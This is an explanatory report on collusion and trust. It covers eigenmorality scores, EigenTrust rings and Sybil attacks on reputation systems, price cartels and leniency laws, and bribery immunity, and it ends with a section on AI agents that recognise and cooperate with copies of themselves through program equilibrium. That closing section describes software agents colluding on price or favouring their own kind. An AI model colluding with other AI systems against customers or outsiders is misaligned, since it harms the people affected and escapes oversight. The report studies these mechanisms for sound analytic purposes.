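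A leader like Southampton's does not need a majority. If outsiders outnumber its servants, the servants' hostility gives them poor reputations, while the leader's record matches an honest outsider's apart from the opening moves. Both measures therefore give the leader about the same score as the outsiders. Its Eigenmoses score even rises when it exploits its servants, because the measure counts this as refusing to cooperate with bad players.

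### Would it help to record who started it?

In the original post, Aaronson illustrates the problem of minorities with a society in which 98% of people are kind to each other and cruel to the other 2%, who are also kind to each other and cruel to the majority. Under both measures, the 98% are almost perfectly good and the 2% almost perfectly evil. Aaronson comments that people have often thought about morality this way, but that the result would make modern readers uncomfortable.

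Two days later, Aaronson added an objection from the computer scientist Luca Trevisan that the measures cannot distinguish between a crime syndicate hated by the majority for its crimes and an equally large ethnic minority hated for being different. Aaronson agreed and proposed a new definition, under which moral agents start defecting only against those they have good reason to believe are immoral. He left open when a victim should forgive an aggressor who reforms, and whether people have a duty to act against the immoral or only permission.

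A simple version of this repair counts a player as hostile to another only if it defected first. Aaronson did not work out a version, so the results here are this report's own calculation. If the four attacked the six, the four still score zero under eigenjesus. If the six attacked the four, the four no longer score zero, and each scores three times as much as each of the six.

The repair helps much less in Aaronson's own example, where members of the persecuted 2% would score only about 2% more than their persecutors. Eigenjesus adds up kindness, so a large majority can be cruel to a small minority and still have a nearly perfect score.

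Eigenmoses would penalize the aggressors more severely, but when six people attack four, its scores never settle. After two updates, the six are rated bad and the four good. The four then lose credit because they did not attack bad people, and by the sixth update the ratings have reversed. A workable version would have to avoid counting justified retaliation as kindness.

Aaronson's requirement of "good reason" also depends on what people know. When two groups keep separate records, each can seem to have good reason to attack the other. Aaronson later limited his claim to tournaments in which players can learn how others behave, and rejected the view that whatever a majority believes is right.

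Molnar, Hammond and Fu (2023), in *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that a strategy's moral score should not depend on who else is playing. They average its behaviour over every possible opponent that cooperates with one fixed probability after the strategy cooperates and another after it defects. They measure how often the strategy cooperates, how often its opponent is the first to defect after mutual cooperation, how strongly the strategy responds to its opponent's last move, and how often it copies that move. Strategies that scored higher on these measures tended to earn lower payoffs.

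A group can't improve such scores by adding members. Testing a strategy against new opponents could also distinguish a colluding group from a shunned minority, because it would show how each treats an outsider who cooperates. But this requires access to the strategy or many tests, and an online reputation system usually has only a record of past dealings. The calculations by Molnar and colleagues cover only strategies that react to the last move, which leaves out handshakes and tags.

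### EigenTrust

Aaronson soon learned that others had already used this mathematics to protect file-sharing networks, where users download files directly from one another's computers. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) wanted to keep users away from accounts that answered requests with fake or damaged files. They call each account a peer.

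Each peer i first rates every peer j from which it has downloaded. The local trust s(i, j) is the number of good downloads minus the number of bad ones. EigenTrust changes negative values to zero and divides the rest by their total, so that the trust each peer gives to others adds up to 1:

c(i, j) = max(s(i, j), 0) / sum over all k of max(s(i, k), 0)

This stops a member of a colluding group from giving its friends unlimited praise. However, it gives both strangers and known cheats a score of zero. Subtracting bad files from good ones is also lenient, because a peer that has supplied 60 good files and 40 bad ones gets the same local trust as one that has supplied 20 good files and no bad ones.

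EigenTrust then combines the local ratings into one global score for each peer, through repeated updates:

t = (1 − a)C′t + ap

Here t is the list of global scores, which add up to 1. The term C′t passes each peer's current score to the peers it trusts, in proportion to its local ratings. The list p spreads trust over a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers or earliest users, and a is the share of all trust that goes to them at each update.

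Eigenmorality gives players credit for cooperating with good players. EigenTrust reverses the direction by giving peers credit when trusted peers vouch for them, so a group cannot raise its score just by praising respected outsiders.

Pre-trusted peers are meant to counter mutual vouching. A peer's global score is the share of time a random walker spends there. At each step, the walker moves to a peer that the current one trusts, choosing in proportion to local trust. If the members of a group trust only one another, a walker who enters the group never leaves. With pre-trusted peers, the walker jumps back to one of them with probability a at every step.

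Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on pre-trusted peers being honest, and they suggest choosing very few. In their simulations, these peers rarely had the highest global scores, which makes it harder for attackers to identify them.

Another difficulty, raised by Aaronson's readers, is that people who declare trust only to influence a ranking can choose whatever declaration helps their side. Web links, by contrast, contain real information because pages link to each other for many reasons besides improving their ranks. EigenTrust partly avoids the problem by basing trust on downloads that users want anyway, but a peer can still lie about how its downloads went.

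### What happened when peers vouched for each other

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network with 60 ordinary honest peers and three pre-trusted ones, then added malicious peers until they made up as much as 70% of the total. The malicious peers connected to the best-connected members of the network and answered an unusually large share of requests. Honest peers supplied a bad file by mistake 5% of the time.

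Always choosing the most trusted supplier eventually sent almost every request to a single peer, so EigenTrust chose suppliers at random in proportion to their global trust. It reserved a 10% chance for peers with a trust score of zero, so that newcomers could build a reputation.

| Plan of the malicious peers | Result with EigenTrust |
|---|---|
| Act separately and always supply bad files | About 10% of downloads are bad |
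| Vouch for each other in a ring and always supply bad files | About 10% of downloads are bad |
| Vouch for each other and supply good files half the time | 28% of downloads are bad |
| Divide into honest-looking spies and peers that supply bad files | About 5,000 bad downloads for 400 good files supplied |
| Keep replacing exposed accounts with new ones | The attacker can dominate the newcomers' 10% |
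| Put a virus in one file out of a hundred | EigenTrust does not prevent it |

When 40% of a network belonged to a ring whose members vouched for each other, about 87% of downloads were bad if users chose suppliers at random. EigenTrust cut this to about 10%, much of it due to honest peers' mistakes. Almost nobody outside the ring trusted its members, so they had little trust to pass to each other. Without pre-trusted peers, the same ring gained a great deal of trust.

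The ring did better when it sometimes supplied good files. The 28% figure comes from a network with 20 malicious peers and 53 honest ones, including the pre-trusted peers. To reach it, the ring had to supply as many good files as bad ones, which it wanted to avoid. Peers that supplied more bad files than good ones also lost their local trust over time.

The attack needed fewer good files when some members acted as spies, which supplied only good files, earned trust from honest peers and gave all of it to accomplices that supplied only bad ones. About 400 good files then supported 5,000 bad downloads, whereas a group whose members all supplied both kinds needed more than 1,000. Honest users had no reason to lower a spy's rating, because the spy never cheated them. Like a tournament leader's servants, spies work for another member's benefit, but here the helpers have clean records and the members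 they help do the damage.

The results for large rings are limited because Kamvar and colleagues assume, in their simulations with up to 70% malicious peers, that everyone calculates the scores correctly. The simulations therefore test whether mutual vouching can mislead the formula, but not whether a large group can take over the calculation. A peer could lie about its own score, so EigenTrust has several other peers calculate it and settles disagreements by majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues note that a group with more than 40% of the network could influence those votes.

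### How a little misplaced trust grows

The following calculation is new and does not come from the EigenTrust paper. Suppose honest peers place a share e of their trust in a group, perhaps because of its spies, and the group's members trust only each other. All the pre-trusted peers are honest. If the group holds a share g of all trust, its share after an update is

(1 − a)(g + e(1 − g)).

The group keeps passing its own trust around internally and receives a share e of everyone else's, while a fraction a of the total returns to the pre-trusted peers. The group's share stops changing when

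g = (1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e).

With e = 0.05 and a = 0.1, this is 0.045/0.145, or 31%. The imagined walker averages 22 steps among honest peers before entering the group, then 10 inside it before jumping out.

| Honest peers' trust in the group | a = 0.1 | a = 0.2 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| 5% | 31% | 17% | 5% |
| 10% | 47% | 29% | 9% |

Mutual vouching causes most of this growth. With e = 0.05 and a = 0.1, the group would end up with 4% of the total trust if it passed all its trust back to honest peers. It gets seven times as much by keeping that trust within the group.

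Raising a limits the leak, but it also gives more weight to the pre-trusted peers and less to everyone else's experience. At a = 0.5, half of all trust returns to the few pre-trusted peers at every update. An honest peer that is many links away from them will have a very low score, even if it has always behaved well.

The group gains much more trust if it gets one of its members onto the pre-trusted list. Suppose there are three pre-trusted peers with equal weight and one belongs to the group. Even if no honest peer trusts the group, it ends up with a third of all trust. With e = 0.05 and a = 0.1, it gets 54%.

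The formula for the group's total trust does not include the number of accounts in the group. Once the group has entered the network, adding accounts increases that total only if they attract more trust from honest peers. False identities are mainly useful for attracting that trust or for using the chances a system gives newcomers.

### Why a neutral formula cannot resist false identities

One person can often run many accounts that pose as separate users, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. These accounts form a colluding group that is stable because one person controls every member. On a wiki that gives users credit for edits that survive, for instance, a user could vandalise articles from a disposable account and earn credit by repairing them from another.

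Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric reputation function can resist this attack, except trivial ones, such as a function that gives everyone the same score. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of trust between accounts and not on which accounts they are. Basic PageRank is symmetric, as are eigenjesus and eigenmoses when everyone starts with equal credit.

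Suppose an attacker has a low-ranked account in a network where another user, Maria, ranks first. The attacker creates enough false identities to build a complete copy of the network, including a false Maria. The real and false networks now have identical patterns of trust, so a symmetric function must give the false Maria the same score as the real one. The attacker then owns an account that is tied for first.

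The pattern of trust alone doesn't show which half is real. Telling them apart requires outside information, such as knowing that a particular account belongs to an honest person. Charging for new accounts or requiring effort to open them doesn't remove the problem, but it makes a convincing copy harder to create. Kamvar and colleagues suggested making each new user solve a puzzle that computers could not solve in 2003, such as reading distorted text, which software can now do easily.

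Asymmetric methods measure trust outwards from one or a few chosen accounts. Asymmetry is necessary to prevent attackers from gaining through false identities, but it is not sufficient. EigenTrust is asymmetric, yet with e = 0.05 and a = 0.1, an attacker can use one false identity to raise its own score from 4% of all trust to 16%. The attacker's main account gives all its trust to the false one, which gives all its trust back.

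That gain disappears if a user scores each account by its strongest single chain of trust, where a chain's strength is the product of its links' values and no link can exceed 1. If the user trusts a friend at 0.9 and the friend trusts the attacker at 0.5, the attacker scores 0.45. Every chain to a false identity must pass through the attacker, so no false identity can score more than 0.45. A chain that goes out to false identities and back can't raise the attacker's own score either. Cheng and Friedman proved that certain asymmetric methods resist false identities.

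Using only the strongest chain discards information, though, because ten independent recommendations count for no more than the best one. A system that adds recommendations up needs another way to distinguish ten people from one person with ten accounts.

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, by Tran, Min and colleagues, describes SumUp, a system that collects votes on online content through a network of trust between users and limits how many votes can pass along each link. If honest users have created three trust links to an attacker, then with high probability the attacker can get no more than three false votes through, even with 10,000 accounts. The attacker still has a reason to win the trust of more honest users, but that takes more effort than opening accounts.

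These methods limit how much influence any group can gain from a given amount of outside trust, so a group of real people faces the same limit as a collection of false identities. None of them needs to identify the colluding group first, which helps because detection can be unreliable.

The results are less settled for networks in which members do work for one another, such as sharing files or bandwidth. Sven Seuken and David Parkes argued in 2011 that any reputation method meeting three requirements allows highly profitable attacks with false identities. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021) shows that this does not follow under stricter definitions of what an attacker gains, and proposes a minimal set of requirements for resisting such attacks. Cheng and Friedman's theorem still holds, so a system has to treat some accounts differently from others.

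### Choosing whom to trust first

With a common list of pre-trusted accounts, everyone sees the same scores, but whoever writes the list has a great deal of power. In the example of six players against four, suppose each block trusts only its own members. Under EigenTrust, each block's share of all trust then equals its share of the pre-trusted list, regardless of the block's size or the value of a. If all the pre-trusted players belong to the four, the four get all the trust. In Aaronson's example, a list drawn only from the 98% would leave the persecuted minority with no trust.

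Eigenmoses is also sensitive to how much credit each player starts with. If each of the four started with more than one and a half times as much credit as each of the six, the first update would label the four good and the six bad, and those labels would never change. Giving every player equal starting credit favors the larger block, because that block then has more credit in total.

Each user can instead calculate scores from their own position in the trust network. Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* describes this full personalisation as necessary for resisting false identities. An attacker who copies the whole network then can't fool a user who has no trust link into the copy. Nobody has to write a list of trusted users for everyone else, but a newcomer who knows no one still has to rely on someone else's judgement at first.

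Personal scores would let members of the 2% see one another as trustworthy, whatever the majority thought, and would do the same for members of a price cartel or a crime syndicate. Outsiders could protect themselves by refusing to trust such a group, but their low ratings of it would not give its members reason to distrust one another.

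## Price cartels and the laws that turn members against each other

Competition law tries to give the members of price cartels a reason to distrust one another. In a price cartel, firms agree to charge more than they would if they competed. They cooperate with each other by keeping to the agreed price, and even customers who deal fairly with them pay more. In the mid-1990s, for example, five producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, raised its price by 70% within nine months.

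Each member of a price cartel is tempted to undercut the others, because a slightly lower price would win their customers. Many governments add to this temptation through leniency, cancelling or reducing the fine of a member that confesses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts leniency programmes in 61 of the 66 jurisdictions in its *A Decade of OECD Competition Trends, Data and Insights*.

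### How many firms can keep a price high

Suppose n equal firms sell the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. If all the firms charge the monopoly price, they share a total profit of M per period, so each gets M/n. A firm that charges slightly less takes almost the whole of M for one period. The others then start a permanent price war in which nobody makes a profit. Keeping to the agreement is at least as good as undercutting when

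(M/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ M, that is, δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

This is the patience condition for grim trigger, with T = M, R = M/n and P = 0. Two firms need a δ of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. The threshold rises because each member of a larger cartel has a smaller share to lose, while undercutting still wins the whole market.

A period lasts as long as the other members take to notice a price cut and respond. At an interest rate of 8% a year, δ is about 0.98 if they respond within three months, which is high enough to sustain a cartel of about 50 firms. If a member can hide its discounts for two years, δ falls to 0.86, and the cartel can have no more than seven members. Cartel members therefore have good reason to monitor one another's sales.

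Levenstein and Suslow studied more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. Cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high, presumably because firms were less patient. Going by the figures above, though, interest rates alone should rarely break up a small cartel whose members notice cheating quickly. Interest rates probably matter more when cheating is easy to hide or a member urgently needs cash.

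### What fines and confessions change

The following calculation is original to this report. Two firms share a monopoly profit of 100 per period. In each period, the authorities have a 10% chance of detecting the cartel and fining each firm 100. The cartel resumes after detection, but if one firm undercuts the other, a permanent price war follows. A firm that undercuts still risks the fine in that period, because it has already joined an illegal agreement. If the law allows leniency, the undercutting firm can confess before its partner learns of the lower price.

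A loyal cartel member earns 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 40 per period after the expected penalty, worth 40/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor. If undercutting the cartel earns D once and nothing afterwards, staying loyal is at least as good when δ ≥ 1 − 40/D. Without enforcement, a loyal member earns 50 per period, and the threshold falls to 1 − 50/D.

| Law | Loyal member, per period | Firm that undercuts, once | Patience needed |
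|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Fines only | 40 | 90 | 0.56 |
| Fines, and the defector may confess free of fine | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
| The same, and the defector also receives 50 | 40 | 150 | 0.73 |

Leniency adds little here because the confessor escapes an expected fine of only 10. If the chance of detection were 30%, the threshold would be 0.71 with fines alone and 0.80 with leniency. If there were no chance of detection, leniency would have no effect, but a reward of 50 would still raise the threshold from 0.50 to 0.67. Frisch, in a master's thesis on the Dutch leniency programme, similarly concludes from the theoretical literature that leniency can strengthen an authority that looks for cartels itself but can't replace one.

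Firms that respond to a price cut within months easily meet all these thresholds. Much of leniency's effect must therefore come from members' fear that someone else will confess first.

Suspicion can be added to the example of the same two firms with δ = 0.7 by assuming that each thinks the other may undercut this period. If the cartel survives the period, they trust each other again. If both undercut, they share the market, and if both confess, each pays half the fine. With fines only, a firm stays loyal if it thinks the risk of betrayal is below 46%. Leniency lowers that threshold to 25%, because a betrayed firm now faces a certain fine of 100 instead of a 10% chance of one.

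### Cartels in the laboratory

Researchers can't observe the cartels that authorities fail to find, but in a laboratory they can see every cartel and every price. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) report experiments with 390 people in Stockholm and Rome. Participants acted as firms in two-firm markets, and each chose a price from 0 to 12. If both charged the competitive price of 3, each earned 100 points. Their combined profit was highest when both charged 9, which earned each 180. If one then cut its price to 7, it earned 296 and the other earned 20.

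A pair could discuss prices before choosing them if both agreed to. Doing so made them a cartel until someone reported them or the authorities found them. In each round, the authorities had a 10% chance of detecting a cartel and fining each member 200. A participant could report the cartel secretly, before seeing the other's price, or openly, after seeing it. Each pair had an 85% chance of staying together for another round.

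Each participant faced one of four legal regimes. Under the first, cartels were legal. Under the second, a member who reported still paid the full fine. Under the third, leniency, a member who reported alone paid nothing, and under the fourth, the reward scheme, that member also received the other member's fine.

| Regime | Rounds with a cartel | Average price | Average price in cartels | Members who undercut | Secret reports by those who undercut |
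|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartels legal | 96% | 4.9 | 5.0 | 56% | – |
| Fines | 58% | 5.3 | 6.1 | 42% | 0.2% |
| Leniency | 26% | 4.8 | 7.0 | 37% | 70.4% |
| Rewards | 23% | 4.0 | 5.3 | 78% | 90.5% |

Fines reduced the number of cartels but raised the average price, because the remaining cartels charged more. Leniency further reduced the number of cartels by more than half, but prices were about the same as when cartels were legal. Only rewards brought prices clearly below what they were when cartels were legal.

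The patience condition, calculated as for the two firms above, required a δ of at least 0.59 when cartels were legal, 0.69 under leniency and 0.85 with the reward. The chance of another round together was also 0.85, so the reward removed almost all the advantage of staying loyal. Participants formed 120 cartels under the reward regime and reported 118 of them in the first round. Most participants had joined to undercut their partner and collect the fine.

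An earlier experiment by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten found no extra deterrence from rewards. According to Bigoni and colleagues, its participants played only once, so they could not learn from experience that partners would betray them. Even in the newer experiment, people formed slightly more cartels, if anything, under the reward scheme than under leniency. But the rate at which pairs formed cartels that kept prices high in their first round was lower with rewards (1.7%) than with leniency (5.3%).

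### When the threat to report helps the cartel

A member can also use the law to punish a cheat. In the two-firm example, undercutting earns 100, but if the victim then reports the cartel, the cheat pays a fine of 100 and gains nothing. If members believe this threat, the cartel can survive no matter how impatient they are.

A firm that reports the cartel after being undercut has to pay the fine too, so a calculating firm might not carry out the threat to report, but participants in the experiment often did. Under fines, 29% of those whose partner alone had undercut reported the cartel openly, even though it cost them 200 points. When Bigoni and colleagues ran a version in Rome without the option to report, the average cartel price fell from 5.0 to 3.6, so the possibility of reporting had apparently kept prices up.

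In another version of the experiment, participants met a new partner every round, so punishing a cheat could not improve the punisher's later rounds. In that version, 32% of victims reported, compared with 20% in the ordinary version in the same city. People seem to have reported more out of anger than strategy, which makes the threat of reporting believable even though it is expensive to carry out.

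Leniency could strengthen a victim's threat to report the cartel, since a victim who reports no longer pays a fine, but it also lets the cheat report first. If the cheat confesses before the victim sees the lower price, the victim has nothing left to threaten. Most cheats in the leniency regime did this. A leniency programme therefore needs to let a firm confess before its partners discover that it has undercut them.

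Under leniency, distrust kept most cartels from forming, but prices in the remaining ones were still high. Members who undercut their partners after at least one round of successful collusion earned an average of only 119 points a round afterwards, against 160 under fines. Detection by the authorities gave members no reason to distrust each other, and under fines nearly 40% of convicted cartels formed again at once. But after one partner confessed, pairs almost never formed another cartel. Bigoni and colleagues think participants foresaw this and were more careful not to betray a partner they had come to trust.

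It is uncertain how much of this applies to real cartels. Costly revenge is probably rarer there, because a report harms several firms and may bring penalties for the managers themselves. The experiment also used a fixed fine, whereas real fines usually grow with the cartel's duration and profits. The finding that leniency deters new cartels seems safer, because Hinloopen and Soetevent found the same in another experiment, with groups of three. Leniency also lowered prices in their experiment, but members could report only after seeing each other's prices.

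### When leniency makes joining cheaper

A discount on fines also makes cartel membership cheaper. Suppose the two firms from the earlier example can still get immunity after an investigation begins. When the authorities find the cartel, both firms rush to confess, and each has an even chance of being first. The expected fine falls from 10 to 5 per period, so a loyal member earns 45. The patience needed is 1 − 45/100 = 0.55, slightly less than under fines with no leniency. If every member could avoid fines by confessing, the fines would have no effect.

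This assumes that the authorities would have convicted both firms anyway. Suppose instead that they investigate in 20% of periods and win only half their cases without a confession. The expected fine without leniency is still 10. If leniency produces a confession in every investigation, the expected discounted fine is 0.2 × 50, which is also 10, and the threshold returns to 0.60. Late leniency is therefore justified if it leads to enough additional convictions.

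A single firm can benefit from leniency repeatedly. According to FREE Policy Briefs, the European Commission convicted the chemicals company Akzo Nobel of taking part in nine cartels that ran between 1987 and 2007. Akzo received seven fine reductions for leniency, three of them full immunity, and only one increase for being a repeat offender. Six of the cartels included the same partner, Arkema. Akzo may have confessed to old cartels while planning to leave the business for good, so the record doesn't prove that it treated leniency as a discount on its fines. But its past confessions didn't make it an unacceptable partner, although confessions did have that effect among the students in the laboratory.

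Most proposals for preventing such abuse reserve the largest benefit for the first firm to confess. Frisch describes a model of the Australian programme in which discounts for later applicants weaken deterrence, because a firm has less to fear from coming second. *Strategic leniency* (2020) describes a different kind of abuse, in which a firm reports a cartel that never existed, hoping the authorities will fine its rivals. A discount for confession does not prevent this, so the authorities must still check the evidence.

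Rewards could also let two firms take turns reporting each other, collecting each other's fines and losing nothing on average. No pair in the experiment did this, but the firms could exchange only proposed prices, so such a plan was hard to arrange. The authorities can remove this opportunity by keeping the reward well below the fines the other members pay. With a reward of 50 and a fine of 100, for example, a pair would lose 50 each time one firm reported the other.

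Rewards can also go to employees who report a cartel. In a theoretical model that Frisch reviews, a firm in the cartel must then pay employees who know about it to keep quiet, which reduces the profit from collusion. The model supports combining such rewards with leniency for firms. According to Bigoni and colleagues, South Korea and the United Kingdom had introduced rewards for informers by 2011.

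Some leniency programmes exclude the firm that organised the cartel. US law denies leniency to a sole ringleader, while the EU has allowed it since 2002 for ringleaders that did not coerce others. Excluding the ringleader may discourage firms from starting cartels, but it also gives the other members a partner that has no reason to confess. When Bigoni and colleagues tested such an exclusion, it did not reduce the number of cartels, and prices rose. Their cartels had only two members, so excluding one eliminated the race to confess. The rule may do less harm in larger cartels.

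### Did leniency reduce the number of real cartels?

The United States introduced leniency for cartel members in 1978 and strengthened it in 1993. Under the new rules, a firm could get full immunity if it confessed before an investigation began, or before the government had enough evidence to prosecute. The programme also protected individuals, who can go to prison for price-fixing in the US.

*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller 2009) used the number of cartels the government discovered to estimate how the reform affected undiscovered ones. If the reform made detection easier, discoveries should jump at first and then fall as fewer cartels remain to be found. If it also discouraged firms from forming cartels, discoveries should eventually drop below their level before the reform.

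Miller applied this test to every case the government brought over 20 years. According to Frisch, the sample was 342 cartels between 1985 and 2005, and the number discovered jumped after 1993, then fell below its earlier level. *The EU Leniency Programme and Recidivism* (2014) instead reports a return to the earlier level. Even a return to that level would suggest that firms were forming fewer cartels, provided detection remained easier than before, because if they had been forming as many as before, the government should have kept finding more of them.

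Miller's evidence comes from one reform in one country, so another change in the 1990s could have produced the same pattern. Miller controlled for economic growth and the enforcement budget, and checked whether other dates fitted the data better. Studies of Europe have reached mixed results. In a sample of 61 cartels, Brenner found that investigations became about a year and a half shorter after the EU introduced leniency in 1996, but found no sign of deterrence. Zhou, with data up to 2012, found evidence that the EU's revised programme of 2002 worked.

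Frisch suggests that the rules explain the difference. The 1996 programme did not guarantee immunity to the first firm that confessed, and it was fairly generous to later ones. The 2002 version guaranteed immunity and reduced the later discounts, which gave firms more reason to confess quickly.

*Busted Now What* compares countries that introduced leniency laws at different times. It covers 63 countries between 1993 and 2011 and finds that the laws reduced collusion. A coincidence in one country is less likely to explain this result, but governments may have passed leniency laws alongside other reforms that also reduced collusion.

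Levenstein and Suslow found that stronger US leniency had no significant effect on how often existing cartels broke up, but had some association with fewer new cartels forming. This resembles the laboratory result. Leniency seems better at keeping firms from starting a cartel than at splitting one whose members already trust each other.

### Why fewer firms confess

Leniency applications have fallen since 2015. The table shows the yearly changes the OECD reports for jurisdictions outside the United States and an index calculated from them.

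| Year | Change in applications | Index (2015 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | −17% | 83 |
| 2017 | −10% | 75 |
| 2018 | +5% | 78 |
| 2019 | −14% | 67 |
| 2020 | −46% | 36 |
| 2021 | +12% | 41 |
| 2022 | +23% | 50 |
| 2023 | +58% | 79 |
| 2024 | −20% | 63 |

The largest fall in applications came in 2020, when the pandemic stopped the authorities from searching offices, which gave firms less reason to fear discovery. But the decline had begun earlier, and applications in 2024 were still more than a third below their 2015 level. The OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023) considered several explanations. Successful enforcement may have left fewer cartels to report. The authorities may also have relied so heavily on confessions that they stopped looking for cartels themselves, which would make confession less urgent. Complex international cases make cooperation expensive,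 and the risk of prison may lead members to hide their agreements more carefully.

Another possible reason is that customers can sue a firm that has confessed. In the two-firm example, suppose a convicted firm owes its customers 30 on top of any fine. Undercutting and confessing then brings 100 − 30 = 70. Undercutting without confessing brings 100 − 0.1 × 130 = 87, so the firm stays silent. Competition Policy International's *Does a Drop in Cartel Decisions Highlight Shifting Patterns of Engagement* reports that the fall accelerated in several places that had recently made it easier for customers to sue. But the decline was similarly steep in other places, so lawsuits can't be the whole explanation.

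The number of applications can't show which explanation is correct. If leniency has deterred firms from forming cartels, fewer confessions are a sign of success. But if lawsuits or weak detection discourage confession, there may be as many cartels as before, with less to fear from their own members.

Confessions still start many of the largest cases. In 2025 they led to all three of the UK's cartel cases and two of the European Commission's three, according to JD Supra's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement*. In one of these cases, over car batteries, the firm that confessed avoided a reported fine of $1.13 billion. Worldwide, confessions start a much smaller share of cases. The *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026) attributes 11% of enforcement actions in 2025 to leniency applicants, 3% to whistleblowers, 32% to complaints and 25% to the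 authorities' own initiative. The origin of the other 29% is unknown.

### Letting the bribe-giver go free

Bribery raises the same problem when the law punishes both sides, because the official and the citizen who paid the bribe each need the other to keep quiet. Basu (2011), then chief economic adviser to India's finance ministry, proposed in *Why, for a Class of Bribes, the Act of Giving a Bribe* to divide them by punishing only the official. He limited the idea to what he called harassment bribes, which people pay to get something the law already entitles them to. For example, an official might hold back a tax refund until the taxpayer pays a bribe.

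Under Basu's proposal, the taxpayer would keep evidence of the payment and report it once the refund arrived. The official would expect this and would not ask for a bribe. The taxpayer hardly belongs to a colluding group, since the official is exploiting them, but punishing both sides gives the taxpayer a reason to keep the bribe secret.

Immunity removes one reason not to report a bribe, but it doesn't reward people for reporting. Suppose the taxpayer pays a bribe of 100, and reporting it takes time and trouble worth 10. With immunity alone, reporting leaves the taxpayer 10 worse off. If the state returns the bribe after a conviction, and half of reports lead to one, the taxpayer gains 40 on average by reporting. A firm that leaves a cartel can also profit by winning its rivals' customers, but a citizen who reports a bribe can't. *Legalization of Bribe Giving when Bribe Type Is Endogenous*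 therefore describes a version that rewards disclosure.

The proposal would work badly for bribes that buy something illegal. A builder who pays for a permit to add an unlawful floor gains from the deal and could lose the permit by reporting it. Immunity would make such a bribe safer to offer without giving the builder any reason to expose the official. The economist Jean Drèze therefore asked how courts would tell these bribes from harassment bribes, though he set that problem aside in *The bribing game* (Dreze, 2011) to examine harassment bribes on their own. In an ambiguous case, the builder would claim to have been entitled to the permit.

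Others objected that legalising the payment would make bribery seem acceptable and so increase it. *Legalizing Bribery*, from Law and Other Things, replies that this exaggerates how closely people's morals follow the law. The objection would be weaker still if the law granting immunity also stated clearly that the official's demand is a crime.

Retaliation is harder to deal with, because a citizen who reports an official may need the same office again. Klaus Abbink and colleagues tested Basu's idea in a laboratory experiment published in 2014. They found that immunity could reduce corrupt demands, but less so when citizens had little to gain from reporting or when officials could retaliate. Paying citizens to report helped counter the effect of retaliation.

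## AI agents that favour their own kind or collude on price

Leniency laws work because cartel members cannot be sure what their partners will do. Computer programs could remove that doubt by reading each other's code before choosing a move. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) analysed a prisoner's dilemma played only once, where each player submits a program that can read the other's code.

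The main example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the program defects and that player gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once. Tennenholtz extended the idea to any number of players. Everyone submits the same program, which contains an agreed plan, and if one player's text differs, the other programs hold that player to its minimax payoff. A single round can then support much the same range of payoffs as the folk theorem allows in repeated games.

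*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gives the name CliqueBot to a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. These copies form a colluding group that no mimic can cheat, because any program with identical code is itself a CliqueBot and will cooperate.

The same test excludes harmless variants. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a programmer who adds a comment to the code. The comment doesn't change what the program does, but the original now defects against the commented version. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey, calls CliqueBot "a poor citizen" for this reason. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to accept, but someone would have to write the list in advance.

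### Proof instead of identity

Barasz and colleagues have programs search for a proof instead of comparing texts. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as FairBot's rules of proof are sound, no other program can exploit it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious because each needs a proof about the other. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If S is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and S is true. The system can prove this from the two programs' definitions, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S. Both FairBots then find the proof and cooperate. The argument depends on what the programs do,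 so it still works if they are written in different programming languages.

FairBot also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, earning 3 where it could have earned 5. PrudentBot, a second program from the same paper, cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program defects against always-defect. These are each program's payoffs:

| Program | Exact copy | Rewritten copy | FairBot | Unconditional cooperator | Always-defect |
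|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

PrudentBot is as safe as CliqueBot and exploits the same unconditional cooperators, but it also cooperates with reciprocators it can recognise by proof. In a population of CliqueBots and FairBots, the CliqueBots must be more than half the population to score higher than the FairBots. Other colluding groups also need a majority when they play long matches against reciprocators.

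FairBot as described may have to search through proofs of any length. Barasz and colleagues note that Löb's theorem has versions for programs that stop searching at a fixed length. According to *Math for AI safety*, researchers have since checked this kind of cooperation by computer. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a simpler method based on simulation. The program has a small probability of cooperating without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its move. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other for ever.

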